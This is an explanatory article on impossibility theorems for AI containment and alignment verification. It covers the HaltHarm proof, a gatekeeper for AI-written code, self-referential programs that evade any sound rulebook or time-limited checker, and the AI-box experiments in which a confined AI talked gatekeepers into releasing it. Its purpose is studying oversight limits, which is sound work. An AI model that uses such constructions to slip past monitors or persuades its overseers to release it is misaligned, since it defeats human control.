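# Impossibility theorems for AI control and alignment, and proofs that safe systems exist

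## What impossibility theorems and existence proofs say

An impossibility theorem proves that nothing of a stated kind, such as a test, rule or machine, can meet a set of requirements. An existence proof shows that at least one thing of a stated kind exists. Researchers have published both about advanced artificial intelligence. Most of the impossibility theorems concern whether people could check, control or contain a very capable AI system, while the existence proofs concern whether a system that acts as people want is possible at all. Much of the work on impossibility rests on mathematics from the 1930s to the 1950s about what computer programs can and cannot compute about other programs.

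In *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey of several dozen impossibility theorems, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) describe such a theorem as showing that a problem has no solution "as described in the claim". One of their examples, Fermat's Last Theorem, shows why that qualification matters. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. When n is 2, there are infinitely many solutions, such as 3, 4 and 5. Theorems about AI can be just as sensitive to their wording, so it helps to begin with the definitions.

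### Superintelligence, control, containment and alignment

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's description of a superintelligence as an entity "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Because nobody can prove a theorem about that description as it stands, the paper substitutes a machine whose program R takes the state of the world as its input D and acts on the world according to its output, R(D). The main requirement is that R can imitate any other program. An ordinary interpreter for a programming language can do this, given enough memory, so the formal definition includes many programs that are not superintelligent, and the proof uses no fact about intelligence.

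Control is people's ability to direct, correct or stop a system. Brcic and Yampolskiy define it more abstractly, for any two systems: A controls B when A can influence B to bring about the states of the world that A desires. They add that such control is not enough for safety, since people often make unsafe choices.

Containment is narrower. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some control strategy prevents it from acting when there is reason to predict that it will harm humans, and allows it to act otherwise. Switching every machine off would prevent all the harm, but it would not be containment, because it would also stop machines from acting when there is no reason to predict harm.

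Alignment has several meanings. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, call a system aligned if it implements its intended goals. They distinguish specifying the goals (outer alignment) from whether the system pursues them as specified (inner alignment). Their proof assumes the goals are already specified by a judge function, a computable function that takes an input and the system's output and returns true or false. A system is aligned if the judge returns true for every input. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, allows any division of possible input-output behaviours into acceptable and unacceptable ones, as long as neither group is empty. Brcic and Yampolskiy define alignment as a property of a group of systems in which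 each does at least as well by cooperating as it would if some of them acted selfishly. A proof about one of these targets does not apply to another without further argument, so "aligned" is best read as "acting as a stated target requires", with the target named each time.

### Turing machines and the halting problem

Proving that no program can do a job requires an exact definition of a program. Turing (1936) gave one in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* by analysing how a person calculates with pencil and paper. A Turing machine has a finite number of internal states and a tape divided into squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol. At every step the machine scans one square. A fixed table specifies, for each combination of state and symbol, what to write, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter. One of Turing's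 first examples has four states and prints 0 and 1 alternately for ever.

A Turing machine has unlimited tape and unlimited time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* explains that these idealisations ensure that no function counts as uncomputable merely for lack of time or memory. They also make negative results strong, because if no Turing machine can do a task, no computer that anyone could build can do it either. This inference relies on the Church–Turing thesis, the widely accepted assumption that a Turing machine can compute whatever any mechanical procedure can.

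Turing then showed how to treat machines as data, by writing any machine's table in a standard code and turning the code into a whole number. For the machine that prints alternating 0s and 1s, the number has 47 digits. He also designed a single machine, the universal machine, that takes such a code on its tape and computes whatever the coded machine would compute. It makes precise the familiar idea that one computer can run any program, and it means that a program can take other programs, or even its own code, as input.

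The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops on that input or runs forever. No program can do this. Suppose a program D could. Then we could write a second program, Q, that takes a program p as input and uses D to check whether p stops when given its own code. If D outputs yes, Q loops forever; if D outputs no, Q stops. When Q is given its own code, it therefore stops exactly when D outputs that it doesn't. This contradicts the assumption that D is always correct, so D cannot exist.

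The proof constructs a different program for each tester, and Q is the one that contains D. Another tester might classify Q correctly, but it would fail on the program built to contain that tester.

### Decidable and confirmable

A yes-or-no question about programs is decidable if some algorithm stops with the right answer for every program. Whether a program halts is undecidable, but an algorithm can confirm that a program halts by running it until it stops. This makes the set of halting programs confirmable, meaning that some algorithm eventually answers yes for every member and never for a non-member, though it may run forever on non-members. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) compares such an algorithm to a smoke alarm, because a yes is conclusive but the absence of one is not.

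The set of programs that never stop is not even confirmable. If an algorithm could eventually confirm every program in this set, we could alternate its steps with those of a second algorithm that runs the program and waits for it to stop. For any program, one of the two would eventually finish with an answer, so halting would be decidable, which is impossible.

Pérez-Acle gives a good example of what we can't settle by running a program and waiting. The program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards, looking for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden operation only if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem, is that no such number exists. The program passes every test of up to a million steps, but this establishes very little. A proof of the conjecture would show that the program never performs the forbidden operation. However, no algorithm can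 eventually clear every program that never performs the operation while clearing no others.

### Rice's theorem

Halting is a typical undecidable property. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved a general result about properties that depend only on a program's behaviour. Behaviour here means what output the program gives, if any, for each input. In roughly its modern form, the result is that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. Rice stated the result for the sets of numbers that programs can list, but the content is the same.

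The proof turns a decider for the property into a decider for halting. Call the property P, and suppose that a program which never answers anything lacks P. (If it has P, run the argument on "lacks P" instead, since a decider for one is a decider for the other.) Choose some program B that has P. Now, given any program A and input i, write a new program T that does two things in order:

1. T runs A on i and discards the result.
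2. T then takes its own input and does whatever B would do with it.

If A stops on i, T reaches the second step on every input and behaves exactly like B, so it has P. If A never stops on i, T never answers anything, so it lacks P. Running a decider for P on T would therefore show whether A stops on i. No algorithm can determine this for every A and i, so no decider for P exists.

Rice's theorem covers non-trivial properties of a program's behaviour, but writers on AI sometimes apply it more broadly. Alfonseca and colleagues paraphrase it as covering any non-trivial property of a Turing machine. This is too broad, because having at most 100 states, a property Gumbau Mezquita mentions, is non-trivial and can be checked by counting. Melo and colleagues include among their examples whether an AI ever reaches a certain internal state, although two programs with identical outputs may differ in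 their internal states. (That question is also undecidable for arbitrary programs, but the proof uses the halting problem directly.) Neither slip affects the conclusions about harm and alignment, which do concern behaviour. The distinction matters to anyone looking for a way around the theorem, because a checker can still require programs to be written in a particular form.

The other restriction is the phrase "for every program". Rice added a remark that much of the later discussion overlooked: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions."

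### Constructive and nonconstructive proofs

A constructive existence proof shows how to obtain something, while a nonconstructive one shows only that it must exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Mathematics* illustrates the difference with the familiar proposition that there are irrational numbers a and b such that a to the power b is rational.

A nonconstructive proof that there are irrational numbers a and b for which a to the power b is rational starts with √2 to the power √2. If this number is rational, a and b can both be √2. If it is irrational, it can be a, and b can be √2. Then a to the power b is √2 to the power (√2 × √2), which is √2 squared, or 2. One of the two pairs must work, but the proof doesn't show which. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Mathematics* has a constructive alternative that gives a specific pair. If a is √2 and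 b is the base-2 logarithm of 9, a to the power b is 3.

The same trick shows that undecidability applies only to infinite families of programs, never to one program on its own. For any single yes-or-no question about a fixed program, an algorithm that gives the right answer exists, because it is either the program that prints "yes" or the program that prints "no". This doesn't help an engineer who needs to know which of the two is right.

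### From Turing to AI

It is not quite right to credit Turing with the halting problem, as papers on AI routinely do. Hamkins and Nenu (2024) point out in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* that the word "halt" does not occur in his 1936 paper, whose machines are meant to run forever, printing the digits of a number. Turing's goal was to show that no procedure decides which statements of first-order logic are provable. On the way, he proved that no machine can tell whether any given machine prints infinitely many digits. He supposed that such a tester existed and used it to build a machine that goes through the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. Whenever a number codes a machine that prints forever, Turing's machine copies one digit of that machine's sequence. When it reaches its own number, it gets stuck, because to work out a digit of its own output it must first work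 out that same digit.

From this Turing derived a second result: no machine can determine whether an arbitrary machine ever prints a given symbol. Hamkins and Nenu find the familiar halting argument in a 1952 textbook by Stephen Kleene and the name "halting problem" in a 1958 book by Martin Davis. Lucas's *The origins of the halting problem* also partly supports the case for Davis. Hamkins and Nenu still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit, since the printing and halting problems translate easily into one another. For AI, the printing problem is arguably the more relevant precursor, because a safety inspector would want to answer nearly the same question, whether a machine ever issues a given command.

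Rice's theorem came out of a doctoral thesis at Syracuse University, and researchers applied it to AI decades later. Gumbau Mezquita credits Roman Yampolskiy with introducing "unverifiability" in 2017 as a broad, informal name for the limits on checking proofs, software and the behaviour of intelligent agents. In 2021, Brcic and Yampolskiy listed results on the unverifiability of robot ethics and the uncontainability of AI in the same table as Turing's and Rice's results. The containment theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues, which reduces the halting problem to the problem of deciding whether a program will cause harm, appeared in January of that year.

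Little of the mathematics in these papers is new, and the researchers mostly admit this. Melo and colleagues write that their formal proof could be a restatement of Rice's theorem. Pérez-Acle calls the ingredients of his paper classical and says his contribution is how he organises them. The point open to dispute is usually whether a formal definition of "harm", "aligned" or "superintelligent" captures what people are worried about.

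### Four claims

Discussions of these results tend to run together four different claims.

1. **No safe advanced system exists.** Yampolskiy has argued for this under the name "uncontrollability of AI", which his own survey with Brcic lists as proved only non-rigorously and "under degenerate conditions".
2. **No single test sorts every system correctly into safe and unsafe.** Alfonseca and colleagues, Melo and colleagues, Pérez-Acle and Gumbau Mezquita all prove versions of this, with different definitions of "safe".
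3. **No single method makes every system safe.** *The Alignment Trap* (2025) includes a theorem called "No Universal Alignment Technique", and the corollary of Alfonseca and colleagues, that no one algorithm solves every instance of containment, is a close relative.
4. **At least one safe advanced system exists.** Melo and colleagues argue constructively that there are infinitely many provably aligned systems, though nothing in the counting makes them advanced, while a nonconstructive argument concludes that an aligned superintelligence is possible without showing how to build one.

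The claims differ in where they use "every" and "some". In claim 1, every advanced system fails. In claim 2, every test fails on at least one system, and in claim 3, every method fails on at least one system. In claim 4, at least one system succeeds. Only claim 1 directly contradicts claim 4.

Titles cause much of the confusion. Alfonseca and colleagues prove claim 2, although their title, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, sounds like claim 1. They explain their corollary as meaning that "no single algorithm can find a solution for an arbitrary instance" of the problem. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that generality and certifiable safety are in tension by mathematical necessity, but allows that one can verify one fixed system at one moment. To prevent the misreading, Pérez-Acle lists claims the paper does not make, including that deployed agents fail or that gatekeeping is hopeless. Melo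 and colleagues defend both claims 2 and 4. They show that no program can check an arbitrary AI for alignment, and therefore recommend building AI systems that are aligned by design.

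## Why no program can tell whether every program is harmful

The containment theorem is the best-known proof that no single test can sort every AI system into safe and unsafe. Alfonseca and colleagues posted it in 2016 and published a revised version in 2021. The proof is short and correct, but people disagree about how much it has to do with superintelligence.

### Harm, Control and HaltHarm

Alfonseca and colleagues start by assuming that someone has already written, in a precise programming language, control strategies that would guarantee that a superintelligence harms nobody. Applying them takes two functions. Harm(R, D) takes a program R and its input D, and returns true if running R on D would harm humans and false otherwise. Control(R, D) computes Harm(R, D), disables R if the result is true and lets R run if the result is false. Control is trivial to write once we have Harm, so the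 remaining question is whether Harm can be written.

To prove that Harm cannot exist, they describe a program called HaltHarm. Its input is a pair, consisting of a Turing machine T and an input I for that machine. It does two things in order:

1. It runs T on I.
2. It runs HarmHumans(), a routine that harms people and finishes in a finite time.

The first step hurts nobody, because T only calculates and has no connection to the outside world. HaltHarm therefore harms people exactly when T eventually stops on I. If Harm gave the right result for every program and input, we could find out whether T stops on I by computing Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)). That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so there is no such function. This is Theorem 1 of the paper. According to the paper, computing Harm would also require simulating R in isolation, but the proof doesn't depend on this and rules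 out every method, including reading R's code without running it.

For any proposed checker H, we can also construct an input on which it fails. We first define a machine T that takes a machine's code p and computes H(HaltHarm, (p, p)). T loops forever if the result is true and stops if it is false. H then fails on HaltHarm when HaltHarm is run on T together with T's own code.

- If H returns true, T never stops and HaltHarm never reaches its second step, so H has raised a false alarm.
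- If H returns false, T stops and HaltHarm goes on to harm people.
- If H never returns anything, T never stops either. HaltHarm is harmless, but nobody learns this from H.

Returning false for a harmful program is the only dangerous failure of these. A cautious designer can avoid it by building a checker that returns false only when it has found a proof of harmlessness, but for some harmless programs that checker will raise a false alarm or give no answer.

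### From all programs to superintelligent ones

Theorem 1 concerns programs in general. To apply it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues add Assumption 2, which has two parts. The first is that a superintelligent program R can simulate a universal Turing machine, and that its input D can be anything such a machine could run on. The second is that R's language contains at least one explicit operation, HarmHumans(), that harms humans in a finite time. They conclude that the containment problem is incomputable (Corollary 3).

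If Control has to work for every program, the corollary barely needs the assumption, since a Control function that always made the right choice would reveal the value of Harm. The assumption matters for the claim people care about, that Control is impossible even if it only has to work for superintelligent machines. This follows immediately from the paper's definition of a superintelligent machine, but the argument is rather unsatisfying because even a two-line program meets that definition. HaltHarm qualifies because it can run any Turing machine and act on the world.

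To strengthen the result, suppose that S is a superintelligent and harmless program. We can modify S so that it behaves as before while running T on I in the background, and calls HarmHumans() if T ever stops. The modified program is slightly slower than S but otherwise as capable, and it is harmful exactly when T stops on I. So no checker can be right about every superintelligent program either.

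This version, the most relevant form of the theorem, also assumes that a harmless superintelligence S is possible. If every superintelligence were harmful, a checker for superintelligences could always return true and never be wrong. The theorem therefore can't be evidence that safe superintelligence is impossible.

### Testing the premises

The first half of Assumption 2 is hard to deny as a claim about ability. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine, and it would be odd if a superintelligence could do less. But the ability to run any program is not enough to make harm undecidable. The first step of HaltHarm can run any program, and the proof relies on that step being harmless. Harm becomes undecidable only because a harmful action follows if the calculation stops.

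The proof relies heavily on HarmHumans(), an explicit harmful operation in the programming language. This makes the checker's task easier than it would be in reality, where harm isn't labelled, and the checker still fails. But it also makes harm far too easy to prevent. If all harm came from this operation, a monitor could let every program run and interrupt it just before it executed HarmHumans(), which would prevent all the harm in the model without stopping any harmless program. The theorem still holds, because it only rules out predicting harm before a program starts, which is when Control has to decide whether to disable it.

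Outside the theorem's formal model, the monitor has a harder job because a system can harm people through the same channels it uses to help them. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, describes a series of experiments in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, played a confined AI and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it. Yudkowsky succeeded in three out of five, using only a chat interface. No instruction in a chat program corresponds to HarmHumans(), and the theorem has no bearing on whether a monitor could recognise a harmful message in time.

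Theorem 1 also assumes that containment must allow everything harmless. A verifier, meaning a procedure that takes a system and outputs whether it meets a safety requirement, is sound if it never approves an unsafe system and complete if it approves every safe one. A verifier that rejects everything is sound. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss a similar case, a superintelligence shut inside a Faraday cage, and object that it would forgo the enormous potential benefits. That is a fair objection to the cage, but a verifier can be useful without being perfect. In the model, a verifier that approves every program whose text contains no harmful operation, and rejects the rest, is sound, quick and approves infinitely many programs. Theorem 1 allows such a verifier because it only rules out those that are sound, complete and certain to finish.

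Iyad Rahwan, one of the paper's authors, draws a stronger conclusion in *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, a Max Planck Society press release about the study. He says a containment algorithm is unusable because one might not know whether it was still analysing a threat or had stopped to contain it. This seems too strong. An engineer can make the algorithm usable by setting a time limit and blocking any program it hasn't cleared by then, though this also blocks some harmless programs.

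The last premise is that harm is a definite yes-or-no event. Fox quotes the philosopher Derek Leben, who asks whether it harms people to insult them, lie to them or trespass on their property, and how likely an injury must be before an action counts as harmful. These questions are problems for anyone who has to write the function Harm, but even if it could skip every borderline case, it would still fail on HaltHarm, which either calculates forever or does something that everyone agrees is harmful.

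Harm through inaction, which the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics forbids, is a bigger problem for the proof. If calculating forever while people need help counts as harm, HaltHarm is harmful whether or not T stops, and the reduction fails. We can repair it by replacing HarmHumans() with whatever helpful behaviour would make a program harmless, so that the new program is harmless exactly when T stops. The repair works if some program is harmless by this standard and if late help still counts as help. If help had to arrive by a fixed deadline, the question would concern only a limited number of steps and would be decidable.

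The paper's wording is also slightly inconsistent. It calls a machine containable if some strategy stops it when there is "a reason to predict" harm, but Harm(R, D) must return true exactly when there would be harm. Whether we have a reason to predict harm depends on our evidence, and an ordinary procedure could settle it, for example by estimating the risk for an hour and blocking anything above a threshold. That procedure would sometimes be wrong about what happens. A passage in the 2021 version, absent from the 2016 one, allows for such errors and describes the best case as an arbitrarily small but positive error rate. But an error rate is defined over some population of programs, so a low rate among ordinary programs gives little assurance about a program designed to fool the checker.

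### Can we recognise a superintelligence?

Alfonseca and colleagues also argue that we might be unable to recognise a superintelligence if one arrived, since whether a machine is intelligent is undecidable too. They rely on Rice's theorem, but state it without its restriction to properties of behaviour. Fox argues that this is a mistake. If ChatGPT gave the same replies but took a year to produce each one, we would presumably think it less intelligent. If intelligence depends partly on speed, it isn't a property of input-output behaviour alone, and Rice's theorem doesn't apply.

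Fox extends the criticism to containment. Fox's definition requires that a contained machine not leak dangerous information, even through its internal workings. One machine might write a secret on its tape, erase it and then give a harmless output. Another might give the same output without ever writing the secret. Anyone watching the first machine's memory could read the secret, so two machines can behave identically even though only one is contained. Fox concludes that whether containment is decidable remains an open question.

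The criticism is right about intelligence, where the paper has no other argument. It weakens the result about harm much less, because the proof of Theorem 1 uses the halting problem directly, without Rice's theorem. A property can also depend on a program's internals and still be undecidable. For example, no program can decide whether any given program has an even number of states and never harms anyone. We can add an unused state to any program with an odd number of states, so a test for this property would give us a test for harm. Fox accepts that depending on internals does not by itself make a property decidable, and even suspects that containment is undecidable.

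### Arbitrary programs and designed programs

The Max Planck Society's press release announced that it would be "fundamentally impossible to control a super-intelligent AI". A few weeks later, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge published a reply, partly because popular summaries had presented the theorem as showing that nobody could design a complex AI system without unintended consequences. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) makes what has become the standard objection, which is that the theorem is about a procedure that works for arbitrary programs, but engineers study particular programs. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is entirely predictable, and people have formally verified much larger programs, including an operating system. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical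 statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

This is correct, but a theorem of this kind can still apply to a single designed program. The proof of Theorem 1 keeps one program, HaltHarm, fixed and varies only its input. An engineer who understands every line of HaltHarm still has no general method for telling which inputs lead to harm. The same is true of any fixed system that runs whatever code it receives and may then do something harmful depending on the outcome.

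How much this should worry an engineer depends on what they need to know. Whether a system is harmless on every input is one question about one program. For HaltHarm the answer is obviously no, because it is harmful on some inputs, so nobody should switch it on. Undecidability causes trouble for an engineer who wants to keep using such a system on its safe inputs and block all the others.

A good design can remove the problem. If HaltHarm's second step instead printed the result of T on a screen, it could still run any program, but one line of reasoning would show that it is harmless on all of its infinitely many inputs, provided that printing is harmless. CSER suggests engineering an AI so that it does not execute arbitrary subroutines. That would be sufficient, but it is enough to ensure that no harmful action can follow from the result of an arbitrary computation.

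Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They grant that formal verification works for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs, such as those for train scheduling. But they argue that it can't help with superintelligence, because machines meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change will use Turing-complete languages (which can express any computation) and take the state of the world as input. The point about languages is weak, because one can write the "I am not dangerous" program in any of them. The point about rich inputs and powerful effects is much better, but it is a prediction about engineering and doesn't follow from the halting problem. CSER similarly concedes that a particular system may be too complex for us to predict in practice, even if nothing in computability theory prevents us from doing so.

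### Which half of the test fails

CSER also remarks that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. Pérez-Acle, whose paper dates from November 2026, shows that it takes very little. The paper considers a gatekeeper that must approve or reject programs written by an AI assistant. The gatekeeper can read the code and run it privately for as long as it likes. Harm is replaced by three simpler rules:

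- **Safety.** The program must never perform a specified forbidden operation.
- **Confidentiality.** The program receives a secret, which is either 0 or 1, and must publish the same sequence of values in both cases. Timing doesn't matter.
- **Response.** The program must eventually answer every request, with no deadline.

The forbidden operation is a specified event, which Pérez-Acle explicitly says is not a model of harm. This simplification allows a sharper result. Theorem 1 of Alfonseca and colleagues shows that no algorithm can perfectly sort harmful programs from harmless ones, but it doesn't establish whether the difficulty is in identifying the harmful programs or the harmless ones. Pérez-Acle's Theorem 1 treats these two tasks separately. As defined earlier, an algorithm confirms a group of programs if it eventually outputs yes for every member and never for a non-member.

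| Rule | Can an algorithm confirm all violations? | Can an algorithm confirm all compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Yes | No |
| Confidentiality | No | No |
| Response | No | No |

The row on safety is the familiar case. A violation can be confirmed by running the program until it performs the forbidden operation, but no algorithm can confirm compliance for every program that complies. For any computation M, there is a program that runs M and then performs the forbidden operation. This program complies exactly when M never stops, so an algorithm that could confirm all compliant programs could also confirm, for every computation that never stops, that it never stops, which is impossible.

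For confidentiality, the program that runs M and then publishes the secret complies exactly when M never stops, so again no algorithm can confirm every case of compliance. More surprisingly, no algorithm can confirm every leak either, although some are easy to confirm, such as when the reports for two different secrets begin with different values. Consider a program that publishes a 0 immediately if the secret is 0. If the secret is 1, it runs M first and publishes a 0 only if M stops. When M never stops, the program leaks the secret, because the report for secret 0 has an entry and the report for secret 1 stays empty forever. But someone comparing the two reports can't tell an empty report from a late one.

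For similar reasons, no program can recognize exactly the programs that follow the response rule, or exactly those that violate it. Suppose a program handles request number n by running M for n steps, then loops forever if M has stopped and answers 0 otherwise. It answers every request exactly when M never stops. Now suppose a program ignores the content of its request, runs M and answers only if M stops. This program violates the rule exactly when M never stops.

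### Why finite evidence is the reason

Pérez-Acle's Theorem 2 explains the pattern in the table. It covers every rule that judges programs only by their visible behaviour, meaning the operations they perform, the values they publish and the answers they return. A record is a finite list of such events on finitely many inputs. An algorithm can confirm that a program belongs to a group exactly when some algorithm can list a collection of records such that a program is in the group if and only if its behaviour begins with one of them.

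One direction is easy, because if such a collection exists, we can run the program on the relevant inputs and wait for a match with one of the listed records. The other direction follows from two conditions that every confirmable group must meet.

The first is that a program never leaves the group by doing more. Suppose that p is in the group and q is not, although q visibly does everything p does and then something else. We can then write a program that behaves like p while running M in the background, and continues as q if M stops. This program is in the group exactly when M never stops, which no algorithm can confirm, so no algorithm can confirm membership in the group. The group of safe programs is not confirmable for this reason, since a program that does nothing is safe, but one that does nothing for a year and then performs the forbidden operation has done more and is unsafe.

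The other condition is that some finite part of a program's behaviour must be enough to place it in the group. Suppose that p is in the group but no finite part of its behaviour would be enough. Write a program that copies p but also checks whether M has stopped, and stops responding once it has. If the checks depend on the input in the right way, this program behaves exactly like p when M never stops, and shows only a finite part of p's behaviour when M does stop. Membership again depends on whether M runs forever. The response rule fails this condition because a finite record covers only finitely many requests, and the next one may go unanswered.

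Unsafe programs pass both tests. Once a record contains the forbidden operation, nothing the program does later can undo it.

Any rule about visible behaviour must either permit or forbid a program that runs forever without visibly doing anything. If the rule permits some programs and forbids others, no algorithm can reliably confirm that a program is on the same side as this silent one, because a program that has done nothing so far may be about to act. A rule against harmful inaction forbids the silent program, so no algorithm can reliably confirm that a program violates that rule.

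Pérez-Acle concludes from the theorem that if compliance has to be confirmable, the rule should require a program to do something visible, such as publishing a signed attestation before it acts. One can confirm that a program published the attestation, but the attestation might be false, so such a rule provides much less than anyone wants from a safety rule.

### The Goldbach program

These limits apply even to code that anyone can read, such as the Goldbach program. It goes through the even numbers in order, searching for two primes that add up to each one (4 = 2 + 2, 6 = 3 + 3, 8 = 3 + 5, 10 = 3 + 7), and performs the forbidden operation only if it finds a number with no such pair. Each search ends, because there are finitely many pairs to try for any given even number. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true.

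A single even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes would prove a violation, and anyone could verify it by trying all the pairs of smaller primes. No such number exists below 4 × 10¹⁸, so watching the program for any feasible length of time is unlikely to reveal a violation. Showing that the program is safe would take an argument that covers every even number, such as a proof of Goldbach's conjecture.

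Pérez-Acle writes that no rulebook can certify the program unless someone proves the conjecture. This isn't quite right, because a rulebook containing the single entry "this program is safe" makes no mistakes if the conjecture is true. But we have no way of knowing that the rulebook is sound, and a gatekeeper presumably wants to know this.

The status of such programs can change. The Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of primes, has equivalent forms that a program can test number by number. Until recently, a program that searched for a counterexample and performed the forbidden operation if it found one was in the same position as the Goldbach program. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis with the help of Claude, an AI system made by Anthropic. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) describes the proof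 as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a system for checking proofs. The proof is finite and a machine can check it. Together with a proof of the equivalence, it would show that the program never performs the forbidden operation.

### The safe program that a rulebook must omit

One might hope that enough mathematical progress would eventually produce a rulebook that clears every safe program. Pérez-Acle constructs a program that defeats any such rulebook. A checkable rulebook, in the paper's sense, comes with a verifier that examines a program together with a proposed certificate, and always finishes with accept or reject. The rulebook certifies a program if the verifier accepts some certificate for it. Suppose that the rulebook is sound, so that it never certifies an unsafe program. Now write a program q that does the following:

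1. It goes through all possible certificates in order.
2. It runs the rulebook's verifier on each one, to see whether it certifies q.
3. If the verifier accepts one, it performs the forbidden operation.

For this to work, q must have access to its own code. This isn't a problem, since a standard result, Kleene's recursion theorem, shows how to write programs that use their own code in any general-purpose language. (Programs that print their own source code are a familiar example.)

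Suppose the rulebook certifies q. Then q eventually finds the certificate and performs the forbidden operation, so the rulebook has certified an unsafe program. But we assumed the rulebook is sound, so it can't certify q. Therefore q searches forever without finding a certificate and never performs the forbidden operation. So q is safe, but the rulebook doesn't certify it.

The construction is explicit, and q's code is only a constant number of bits longer than the verifier's. A larger rulebook can cover more programs, but the programs it omits need only grow at the same pace. Alfonseca and colleagues cite a similar fact about busy beavers, the Turing machines of a given size that write the most symbols before stopping. For any particular size, some algorithm can identify these machines, but the complexity of the algorithm needed increases without limit as the size grows.

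We can see that q is safe even though the rulebook can't certify it, because our argument used another fact the rulebook can't certify, namely that the rulebook is sound. Anyone who trusts the rulebook therefore has good reason to trust q. If the certificates are proofs in a formal system, this result is closely related to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gumbau Mezquita concludes from that theorem that any consistent framework capable of ordinary arithmetic leaves some true facts about a system's safety unproved.

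Adding q to the rulebook would keep it sound, but applying the same construction to the larger rulebook's verifier would produce another safe program that it omits. We also can't add every omitted program by hand, because each sound rulebook omits infinitely many safe programs. If it omitted only finitely many, adding them would give a rulebook that certified exactly the safe programs, which Theorem 1 rules out.

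A working gatekeeper loses little by not admitting q, which only searches for a certificate that doesn't exist. Pérez-Acle's simulations suggest that randomly generated programs rarely cause this kind of difficulty. Two other theorems in the paper concern ways to cope with undecidability. The first shows that a time limit makes all three rules decidable, although in the worst case a perfect checker must run for about as long as the limit itself. The second shows that a gatekeeper that needs to admit only certain safe programs may be able to admit all of them without admitting an unsafe one.

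## Finite computers, time limits and finite tests

The proofs about HaltHarm and the gatekeeper assume unlimited time and memory, and no real computer has either. A computer with m bits of memory can be in at most 2ᵐ states. If it runs without outside input for more than 2ᵐ steps, it must enter some state twice, and because its state determines what it does next, it then repeats the same loop forever. So we can find out whether it ever does something harmful by running it for 2ᵐ steps and watching.

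This objection to the impossibility theorems is correct. A single method settles the question for every finite machine, so undecidability is no obstacle to certifying one. If the machine takes input from outside, we have to try every input in every state, but the number of combinations is still finite. A similar method works for a neural network that maps an L-bit input to an output and keeps no memory, since there are only 2ᴸ inputs to try. However, trying every case can take an impractical amount of computation.

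| Bits of memory or input | States or inputs | Time needed at a billion per second |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4.3 × 10⁹ | 4 seconds |
| 64 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 585 years |
| 300 | 2 × 10⁹⁰ | 6 × 10⁷³ years |
| 800 (about 100 characters of text) | 7 × 10²⁴⁰ | 2 × 10²²⁴ years |

A gigabyte of memory is 8 billion bits, so the number of states it can be in has about 2.4 billion digits. For comparison, the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, a number with about 80 digits.

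The Goldbach program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture holds for all even numbers. If the program stores its numbers in 64 bits and stops at the largest one, its safety depends only on the even numbers up to about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Mathematicians have already checked roughly the first fifth of that range. Computers could check the rest, but verifying even this program of a few lines would take a lot of computing time.

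Exhaustive checking works perfectly for tiny machines. Pérez-Acle classified all 2,744 machines with three states in a simple model and found that 1,850 are safe and 894 are not. A quicker rule, which approves a machine only if it contains no forbidden operation, never approved an unsafe machine, but it approved only 71.9% of the safe machines with three states and 47.3% of those with five.

### The budget theorem

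One might hope that a clever checker could avoid going through all the states. Pérez-Acle proves that there is a limit to how much time any checker can save. Set a time limit of T steps, and ask whether a program performs the forbidden operation within it. This is decidable, because a checker can run the program for T steps. Now suppose that a checker D is always right about this question, and write a program C that has access to its own code and does two things:

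1. It runs D on C, with the time limit T.
2. If D's verdict is "safe", it performs the forbidden operation. If the verdict is "unsafe", it stops.

If D finishes early enough for C to act within T steps, D's verdict is wrong. But D is always right, so it must run for too long to leave C time to act. C then does nothing forbidden within the limit, and D can correctly classify it as safe. D therefore needs at least some fixed fraction of T steps, allowing for the overhead of running one program inside another. Reading the code instead of running it doesn't help, because the argument applies however D works.

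C is also short, because it contains only D, a few fixed instructions and the number T, and a limit of a trillion steps can be written in 40 bits. Each further bit doubles both the limit and the time D needs. So the running time of an always-correct checker can't be polynomial in the length of the program and the number of bits in T.

Pérez-Acle applies this to finite machines by setting T to 2ᵐ. An always-correct checker then needs on the order of 2ᵐ steps for some program whose code is a fixed multiple of m bits long. But C has to run D, which may take far more than m bits of memory, so the theorem does not establish whether programs that fit into m bits of memory take that long to check.

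By the same trick, a checker that is never wrong about those programs needs at least roughly as much memory as they do. If it needed much less than m bits, a program could run the checker on itself, do the opposite of the verdict, and still fit into m bits.

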